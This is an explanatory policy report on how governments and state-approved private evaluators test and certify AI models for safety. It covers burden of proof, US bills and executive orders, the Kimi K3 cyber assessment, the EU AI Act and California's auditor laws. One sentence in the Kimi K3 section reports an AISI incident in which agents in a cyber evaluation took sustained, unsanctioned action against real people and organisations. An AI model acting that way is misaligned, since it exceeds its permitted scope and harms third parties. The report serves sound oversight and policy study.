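# Government Certification of AI Safety Evaluations: Legal and Evidential Standards

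## What it means for a government to certify a safety test

Government certification of AI safety is a formal statement by a public body or an organisation with recognised authority that a named AI model meets a stated standard for avoiding serious harm. Members of Congress have drafted versions of the idea since 2023. Most of the vocabulary is older, because governments already inspect meat, certify amusement rides and approve the private firms that check radio transmitters.

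Certification starts with a safety evaluation, which is a structured test of a model's capabilities or tendencies relevant to serious harm. In a simple evaluation, biologists write several hundred requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen, a tester sends each request to the model, and specialists grade whether the reply would give an attacker real help. The testers end up with a count of the helpful replies and a description of how they got it.

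*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes testing, which produces information about a thing, from attestation, which is a statement that the thing fulfils certain requirements. A count from a test therefore doesn't certify anything by itself. Somebody has to review the information and decide whether the requirements are met before an attestation is issued. An attestation from the manufacturer is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. "Certification" strictly means an attestation from an organisation independent of both the manufacturer and the user. A government agency that tests a model on the public's behalf fits that description. An agency that tests a model because it wants to buy it fits less well, since it is then a user.

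In designation, the state recognises a laboratory or audit firm as competent, and the firm then carries out the assessments. Designation implies nothing about any model. An earlier edition of the international vocabulary, which the German metrology institute PTB reproduces, defines designation as governmental authorization to perform specified assessments. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, recognises private laboratories in this way and audits them afterwards. The Federal Communications Commission approves private certifiers of radio transmitters and requires them to keep checking samples of devices they have certified. California's SB 813 extends the approach to private AI auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations.

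Under a licensing rule, a developer may not release a model without official permission. A certificate can be voluntary, but it becomes a licence once the law forbids release without it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, classes mandatory pre-release certification as licensing. A public body commits itself least when it only publishes its methods and results and leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

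### Four statements of rising strength

Talk of "certifying a safety test" leaves it unclear what the government is vouching for. The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), permits assessment of almost anything: a product, a process, an organisation, even a claim. So a public body that holds a test record might say any of these:

1. "We ran this test and saw this result."
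2. "A competent evaluator ran it."
3. "The model meets standard S."
4. "The model is safe."

In an invented example, testers sent 500 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen to version 1.2 of a model called Larch. They wrote all the requests in English and used the developer's ordinary interface, with its safety filters switched on. Graders found no usable help in any reply.

If the testers kept honest notes, a government needs only those notes to state what test it ran and what it saw. That statement describes one series of events, and it stays true even if the test was poor.

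To certify that a competent evaluator ran the test, the government needs facts from outside the test record. It needs to know whether the graders could recognise usable help, whether the developer paid them, and whether the developer chose them. A result of zero dangerous answers can't show that the graders were competent, because graders who missed such answers would report the same result as graders who had none to find.

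Suppose standard S allows a model to give usable help with fewer than one in a thousand such requests, in any major language, even when users try to trick it past its refusals. Larch's testers used only English and did not try to trick the model, and repeating the same test would not fill either gap. (Whether 500 replies with no usable help can establish a rate below one in a thousand, even in English, is a separate statistical question.) The government could say that Larch had met one part of S in the testing done so far, which is a much weaker claim than that Larch meets S.

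Even a model that met S in full might not be safe, because S covers pathogens but not breaking into computer networks or what happens when someone removes the filters. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the problem with a coffee pot, where a standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. With AI, nobody has a complete list of the hazards a standard would need to cover.

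A broader standard would help with that, but it would not solve a second problem. Calling a model safe includes a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and no test supplies that judgment. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as demonstrating that *specified* requirements are fulfilled, and "safe" alone specifies none. A legislature could define "safe" as "meets standard S", but "safe" sounds more reassuring, and most readers would take it to mean more than that. A careful certifier would therefore certify only that the model meets standard S, and publish S with the certificate.

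NTIA's full report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), draws a related distinction between whether the claims made about a system have been substantiated and whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthiness. A developer can meet the first standard by claiming very little. If Larch's developer claims only that the model refuses English-language pathogen requests through the ordinary interface, the record supports that claim fairly well, but the public learns almost nothing about the risks it cares about.

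### Who has to prove what, and how surely

Suppose an agency studies Larch's record and cannot tell whether Larch meets S. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. Larch gets no certificate if the developer carries the burden, but it gets one if the government has to show that Larch fails S before withholding a certificate.

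NTIA thought companies should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, throughout the life of the system. It quoted a framework from three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, under which "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful." Taken literally, this would require companies to prove the absence of every harm, which nobody can do. The requirement becomes workable only once a standard like S specifies which harms count and at what rate.

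The agency may refuse a certificate because it found that Larch fails S, or only because nobody has shown that Larch meets S. ISO/IEC note that an assessment can end with a demonstration that requirements are not fulfilled. A finding of that kind needs its own evidence. A missing certificate is not evidence of danger unless the agency has also found that Larch fails S.

The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the decision-maker may accept it. An official might need to think it more likely than not that Larch meets S, or might need to be nearly certain. In its discussion of proof, NTIA assigns the burden but does not set the standard. This is a large omission, because a company could meet its burden with weak evidence if the standard is low.

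Under either rule, the agency can make two kinds of error. It can certify a model whose true rate of harm exceeds the accepted limit (a false certification), or it can refuse a model that is acceptable. Even an honest and careful agency can make either error, because a test only samples a model's behaviour and the sample may be misleading. For a given body of evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. An official who insists on near certainty, for example, will certify fewer unsafe models but refuse more acceptable ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Larch's testers could send more requests, in more languages, and make determined attempts to trick the model, but this would take more money and time.

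For a test about pathogens, false certification seems the worse error, since it could contribute to a great many deaths, while a wrongful refusal deprives some users of a useful product. But wrongful refusals can also leave people using flawed products. In its comment to NTIA, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned that licensing could slow the correction of errors in products already on the market as well as the release of new ones. If the new version of Larch fixes a flaw in the old one, people keep using the flawed version for as long as the new one is wrongly refused. The effect of a refusal also depends on the scheme. Larch can still reach its users uncertified under a voluntary scheme, but not under a licensing scheme, so a standard of proof that is sensible for one could be much too strict or too lax for the other. Where legislators place the burden of proof determines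 which error they risk more, even if they never state a preference.

### Earlier proposals, 2023 to 2024

American debate over certifying AI took shape in 2023, and the proposals from that period are no longer current. That April, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) invited comments by 12 June on measures that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. Goodman records more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations.

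Several of the organisations wanted to require official permission before release, at least for the most powerful models. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models (large models on which others build products). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, proposed pre-release certification of "powerful" systems that would cover information security and safety culture as well as technical safety, so part of the certificate would describe the company rather than the model. SaferAI thought that most risk assessment should happen before training begins because a system can be dangerous during training, which implies that a certificate based on tests of the finished model would come too late.

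Opponents of licensing objected mainly to its effect on competition and its scope. Engine, which represents start-ups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around established companies, and the AI company Generally Intelligent objected to licensing "at this stage" for much the same reason. The security firm Trail of Bits argued that the usual definitions of AI fail to separate it from other software, so a general licensing scheme would impede the use of software generally. This objection is much stronger against licensing all AI than against licensing a handful of frontier models. The competition objection is harder to dismiss, though it also weakens if the duty falls only on developers who can afford to train frontier models.

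NTIA took a middle position in its March 2024 report. It judged mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical, but thought a voluntary regime could help buyers if it was rigorous and independent enough. For systems at high risk of harming rights or safety, it recommended mandatory independent evaluation, certification or both "in some circumstances", sometimes before release. It also asked for certification standards for auditors.

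In July 2023, Axios (2023) obtained a draft bill by Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, under which the Commerce Department would set safety standards and companies would test and certify their own systems. The strictest tier covered AI that affects biometric identification, critical infrastructure, criminal justice or constitutional rights, and a second tier covered areas such as housing, credit and employment. Generative AI needed certification only if a particular application fell into one of the tiers, so a general-purpose model as such could go uncertified. Thune's office preferred self-certification to licensing because it expected fewer bottlenecks in Washington.

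That autumn, FedScoop's *Top Republican working on 'light touch' AI bill* described a revised draft that added a 15-person advisory committee and the possibility of outright bans. Thune, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and four colleagues introduced the bill on 15 November. *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2023) shows that by then only the top tier had to self-certify, while the second tier would file transparency reports.

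Under the vocabulary above, "self-certification" is a supplier's declaration, not a certification. The committee that amended the bill in 2024 made the label worse by changing the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance" to "Certification of Compliance". In the U.S. Congress print of the amended text, the company still certifies its own system to the Secretary of Commerce. It could not do so if it would have known with reasonable care that the certification was materially false or misleading. This rule covers the company's honesty and diligence, but the section does not set how strongly the tests must support the claim, and it leaves the mechanism for determining compliance to a later Commerce plan.

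The same text barred Commerce from using its review of a company's risk report to keep a system off the market. Companies could be punished only after a violation, with a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater, and a possible ban if the violation was intentional. Carnahan and Phelps write that supplier's declarations generally suit cases where the consequences of failure are low, or where suitable penalties or means of withdrawing the product exist. Thune's bill used a supplier's declaration for the systems with the highest stakes and relied on the penalties. This seems defensible for a faulty credit-scoring tool, where a court can order compensation, but it would be a poor fit for a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

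In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the Future of Life Institute called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI introduced in Congress up to then, but found several shortcomings. A Senate committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December 2024 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

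### What the newer proposals leave to settle

The proposals of 2026 rely less on the company's own word. The House discussion draft of June would have independent verification organizations audit frontier developers under Commerce Department oversight, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported. It would also give the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a basis in law and $100 million a year to evaluate systems and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the government stop releases. Under such a power, a developer can release a model unless officials object, whereas a licence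 requires their agreement first. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October also looks to a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

A government can also examine models without committing itself to anything. When the White House was considering early access to new models in the spring, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That objection may go too far, since a published result can influence customers and courts even without a government order. Still, it points to choices that the word "certify" tends to hide. Whoever drafts a certification scheme has to decide who may speak for the government, on what evidence, and with what effect.

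## Testing by government bodies and what they publish

Governments already test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and publish some of the results. In the United States, CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, runs unclassified evaluations. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has also been responsible for assessing models' cyber capabilities on classified tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by voluntary arrangement with their developers. None of these bodies certifies that a model meets a safety standard.

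NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping with voluntary standards. It does not list certifying models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials can assess the model's underlying capabilities.

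When CAISI publishes a result, it makes the weakest of the four statements, that it ran this test and saw this result. When a result stays between officials and the developer, the public gets no statement and can't infer from the silence whether the model did well or badly. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement. In procurement the government tests as a customer, and a good result means at most that the model suits the buyer.

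### The order of 2 June 2026

The classified tests come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) 60 days to set up a process for the tests. NIST had only a consulting role.

The agencies first build a classified set of benchmarks, or standardised tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model reaches it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed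 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which could be well before public release, though press accounts sometimes describe it as 30 days before public release.

The label is close to the reverse of a certificate, because a model earns it by being good at cyberattack. It resembles the third statement ("the model meets standard S"), except that S is a standard of danger rather than safety. A model without the label isn't necessarily safe. It may have fallen below the threshold, or its developer may never have asked for the label. In either case, the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they don't measure dangers involving pathogens.

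The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models will reach a classified threshold, and that the criteria don't go through the public comment that is usual in federal standard-setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the threshold and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have the advantage of taking no money from AI developers. But they already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose judgment they would check.

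Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under Section 3, but not what Congress can enact or what officials can do under other laws. That same month, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market temporarily. Section 3(c) also doesn't remove informal pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' models.

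### The secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary part of the process by its deadline at the start of August, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, it went through the framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The order makes the benchmarking classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework.

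Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources with knowledge of the White House meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, officials from several agencies share the review of the model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The White House encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

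The White House did not let even the companies scan or photograph the final text, so they are essentially relying on memory, Axios reported in a further *Scoop* (2026) on 9 September. That text had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. Smaller firms know even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a left-right coalition that wanted the framework published. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

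Londoño (2026) argues against secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He says people want evaluations as a second opinion on the developer's claims, which a hidden process can't provide. Outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. The public may suspect favouritism if the government clears a model, or a grudge if it blocks one. With a secret process, the public doesn't get even the second of the four statements, that a competent evaluator ran the test. And a reader who isn't allowed to see standard S learns almost nothing from the statement "the model meets standard S".

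Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but thinks they can do that with targeted restrictions and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction in The Daily Signal, saying that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

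A column in Semafor makes a security case for secrecy. It argues that the guidelines mainly give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help with both offensive cyber operations and defence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. The columnist also sees little expectation that anyone can certify a model as "safe", and suspects that there is not yet much of a method to hide. This view of the process seems to fit the order better than Cato's does, since no step in Section 3 ends in a public finding. If it is right, a company that has been through the review should not be able to cite it to customers as evidence of safety.

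Supporters of secrecy also told The Daily Signal that the framework is still changing, but this is a weak reason for secrecy because agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them. In November, for example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help an AI model gives a user beyond what the user already knows.

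DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, shows how much a tester can disclose while keeping the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions about work that could serve good or bad ends, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the data from developers because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. It still published results for about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use.

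It is unclear what passing DualChem would mean, because a model that scores high is a better chemistry assistant and possibly a more dangerous one. Scale ran these tests as a contractor, so the findings are Scale's and not the government's. Scale's head of policy said that officials have to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

### A published result: Kimi K3

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what a government can say publicly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) available for download by 27 July. The two government bodies published their joint assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

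One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2% according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

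The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven.

The institutes put 95% error bars on the ExploitBench scores and on an overall capability score. They calculate the overall score with a method similar to those used in educational testing, and a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's overall score has wider error bars than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

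The network results are less precise. If the ten attempts were independent, one success is compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%, and six successes with a rate between about 26% and 88%, so the ranges overlap. The average number of steps is probably a better guide because it also counts partial progress.

Error bars measure only the noise from running a limited number of tests, so readers also need the assessment's many caveats. The institutes call the results preliminary and say that Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The simulated network has no active defenders, attackers are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a path of attack. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's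 own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its lower capability therefore doesn't show that it is less dangerous to the public than the American models.

The assessment has no pass mark and only ranks Kimi K3 against other models. If those models improved over the next year, a new model with Kimi K3's scores would rank further behind the frontier but be just as able to attack a small company. Suppose a certifier set a pass mark that allowed a model to complete the simulated attack in at most 5% of attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is above the limit, but its true rate could easily be below it. Kimi K3 would therefore get no certificate if the developer had to prove that the model met the limit, but the government would also be unable to prove that the model exceeded it.

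Nearly everything in the assessment is therefore a statement of the first kind, with the record attached. The institutes go further once, inferring that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in a simulation is reasonable evidence for such a modest claim. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that the model could not carry out such an attack.

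AISI also publishes results on closed American models. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks and completed "The Last Ones" twice in ten attempts, but that it failed, like every other model, to break through a simulated industrial control system. AISI has published an incident report on its own testing, after agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Unlike the secret American framework, these disclosures give outsiders some basis for judging the evaluator's competence. Few governments could do the same. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) surveyed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation and verification.

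### What NIST may do, and what Congress would have to add

NIST has no general power to regulate AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to support voluntary standards and a voluntary framework for managing risk. CAISSI's position is weaker still because Congress has not formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in June. The executive branch set it up and has renamed it twice. The second renaming followed a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the order applies only to "non-statutory documents".

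CAISI can test models that developers offer it, or that anyone can download, and publish the results. It could probably also report that a model met a voluntary standard, if a suitable one existed. But it can't make a developer hand over a model, and its findings don't determine whether the model may go on sale. For a mandatory scheme, Congress would have to create a duty to submit models and decide who sets the standard, what the burden and standard of proof are, and what happens to a model that fails.

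The House discussion draft of June 2026 does only part of this. It would give CAISSI a statutory basis and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces these provisions to an older bipartisan bill. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre would also "certify" private auditors, which this report calls designation. In July, the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

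In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would place testing in the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part in testing and supply code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model or release it openly unless its developer was complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

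The bill doesn't seem to require a model to pass anything. Developers may not deploy a model unless they cooperate with the tests, after which they receive a report on the risks. Certification procedures and licensing requirements appear only among the proposals the Energy Secretary would have to send to Congress within 360 days. The sponsors wanted to see test data before choosing a standard. That order is sensible, but in the meantime a developer could presumably submit a dangerous model, receive an alarming report and still release the model lawfully. Daniel Ho of Stanford worried that testing before release is not enough without a system for reporting harms afterwards.

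The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Six companies signed an accord in September 2026, and at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. These auditors will work for the companies. In a statement after the meeting, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That is a conclusion about danger, so it is closer to the fourth statement ("the model is safe") than anything in the Kimi K3 assessment.

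### The European Union's two systems

Levi and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is binding for both "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, and general-purpose models. The Act treats the two very differently.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider will do this itself once the duties apply, so the result is a supplier's declaration. Some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment, go to a notified body, an assessor whose competence a member state has recognised. A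 certificate from a notified body is an example of the third statement.

Under the EU AI Act, nobody issues a certificate stating that a general-purpose model has passed a safety evaluation. Developers of the most capable models must test their own models and reduce serious risks. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. In practice, it has to find a problem before it can act, whereas a developer seeking a certificate would have to show that there wasn't one. If the Commission evaluates a model and takes no action, the developer gains no official endorsement.

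### The false-security objection

Some critics think a certificate would do harm even if officials tested carefully. Lyons (2026) made this argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, a few weeks before the June order, when a formal approval process looked possible. He writes that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs and fails in some ways that nobody has thought to look for. Even developers with full access to their own models can't predict or eliminate the models' false statements, and Lyons doubts that a government programme could do better. He concludes that certifying a model as "safe" gives "at most a false sense of security".

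This objection is strong against the fourth statement but much weaker against a bounded claim, which names the model version, the tests, the conditions and the result. Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench is not misleading just because the model might fail in some unforeseen way elsewhere. A tester can also estimate how often a model gives bad answers to a defined set of requests, even if single answers are unpredictable. But Lyons is right that the tester can't extend that estimate to an attacker who looks for requests outside the set.

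Lyons's own alternative also relies on testing. He praises Anthropic for holding back its Mythos model after in-house tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws. If such tests were good enough to justify withholding a model, they can't be worthless when a government runs them. Lyons could answer that the company knows its model better, and that it was acting on evidence of danger, which is easier to get than evidence of safety. Both points seem correct, but they are reasons to avoid claiming too much when tests find no danger, and governments could still publish the results.

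A harder problem is that people drop the limits of a bounded claim when they repeat it. The institutes compared one Chinese model with its American rivals on a small set of tests that they called preliminary. ThreatCluster's summary reported a significant gap between "US and Chinese AI models". This will happen more readily to a certificate than to a page of scores and caveats, because people are likely to see the certificate as a logo or a line in an advertisement. A certifier could reduce the damage by putting the limits into the certificate's name ("tested for cyberattack only, version 1.2") and forbidding developers to shorten it in advertisements.

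## Private evaluators approved by the state

A government that doesn't want to judge AI models itself can approve private evaluators to do it. Officials then only have to recognise a good laboratory, which is easier than running one, and they never put the state's name on a model. But the public gets less assurance from the state. Approval means only that an evaluator looked competent when officials examined it, before it tested anything. The evaluator may no longer be competent when it runs a test, and even a competent evaluator may do a particular test badly.

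### How California will designate evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge and gives it until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedure for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

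An evaluator that wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO) will apply with evidence of its qualifications and a list of the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply whatever documents the agency needs to check the application. At a minimum, the agency has to consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
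- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- stays independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

Under the conflict-of-interest criterion, an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though it doesn't stop a company from hiring a different IVO the next year if it dislikes the result.

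When the agency writes its suspension procedure, it must consider misrepresentations in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The text doesn't require the agency to inspect IVOs or repeat any of their tests, so the agency may depend on complaints to learn of these problems.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions. The IVO doesn't have to report which models it assessed or how they performed.

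The law also sets no standard for models to meet. Under an earlier version, a seven-member state commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The signed law drops the commission and both sets of standards. The agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

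As a result, each IVO brings its own standard. Two IVOs could both report that a model meets "our standard" and mean different things, and a developer could choose the IVO whose benchmarks best suit its model. The agency can limit this by rejecting applicants with weak methods, but it would then be setting a standard indirectly, one application at a time.

SB 813 states twice that none of this amounts to the state certifying a model. The agency must post a prominent notice that its published criteria are not a "recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model", and a later provision says the same of the whole chapter. Both statements are accurate, since no official will have looked at a model, but customers may not notice them. A developer could truthfully advertise that a "state-designated organization" had assessed its model, and SB 813 has no rule about such advertisements.

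The law expressly does not make an assessment a condition of developing or deploying a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. A developer might still want an assessment to reassure customers or to use as evidence in a lawsuit, where a court may treat it as relevant but not conclusive. An early draft of the bill would have given certified developers some protection from liability.

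### Auditors in a registry, in Illinois and in the White House Accord

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Its chaptered text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor mainly has to pay a fee, list any accreditations, and file a description of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor. California therefore vouches for neither the model nor the registered auditor, and it attests to "demonstrated expertise" only for IVOs.

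Under AB 1405, the company chooses the auditor, pays it "reasonable compensation", and receives the report. The auditor judges the company's controls and processes, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. The report must describe its limitations, including any evidence or access the auditor lacked. The auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit, but they may do so once their work on it ends. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards.

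It's not clear how many audits the registry will cover at first. As of July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection knew of no California law that required an independent audit of an AI system, although legislators had proposed several. One reason, according to business groups in a letter the committee quotes, is that the existing AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". The groups represent companies that would have to pay for the audits, but their complaint about missing standards is hard to dispute because SB 813 leaves each IVO to propose its own methods. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

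Illinois requires developers to hire private auditors, whereas California approves evaluators but does not require developers to use them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, obliges frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, so it presumably also pays. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in frontier safety, but the state does not designate or approve auditors.

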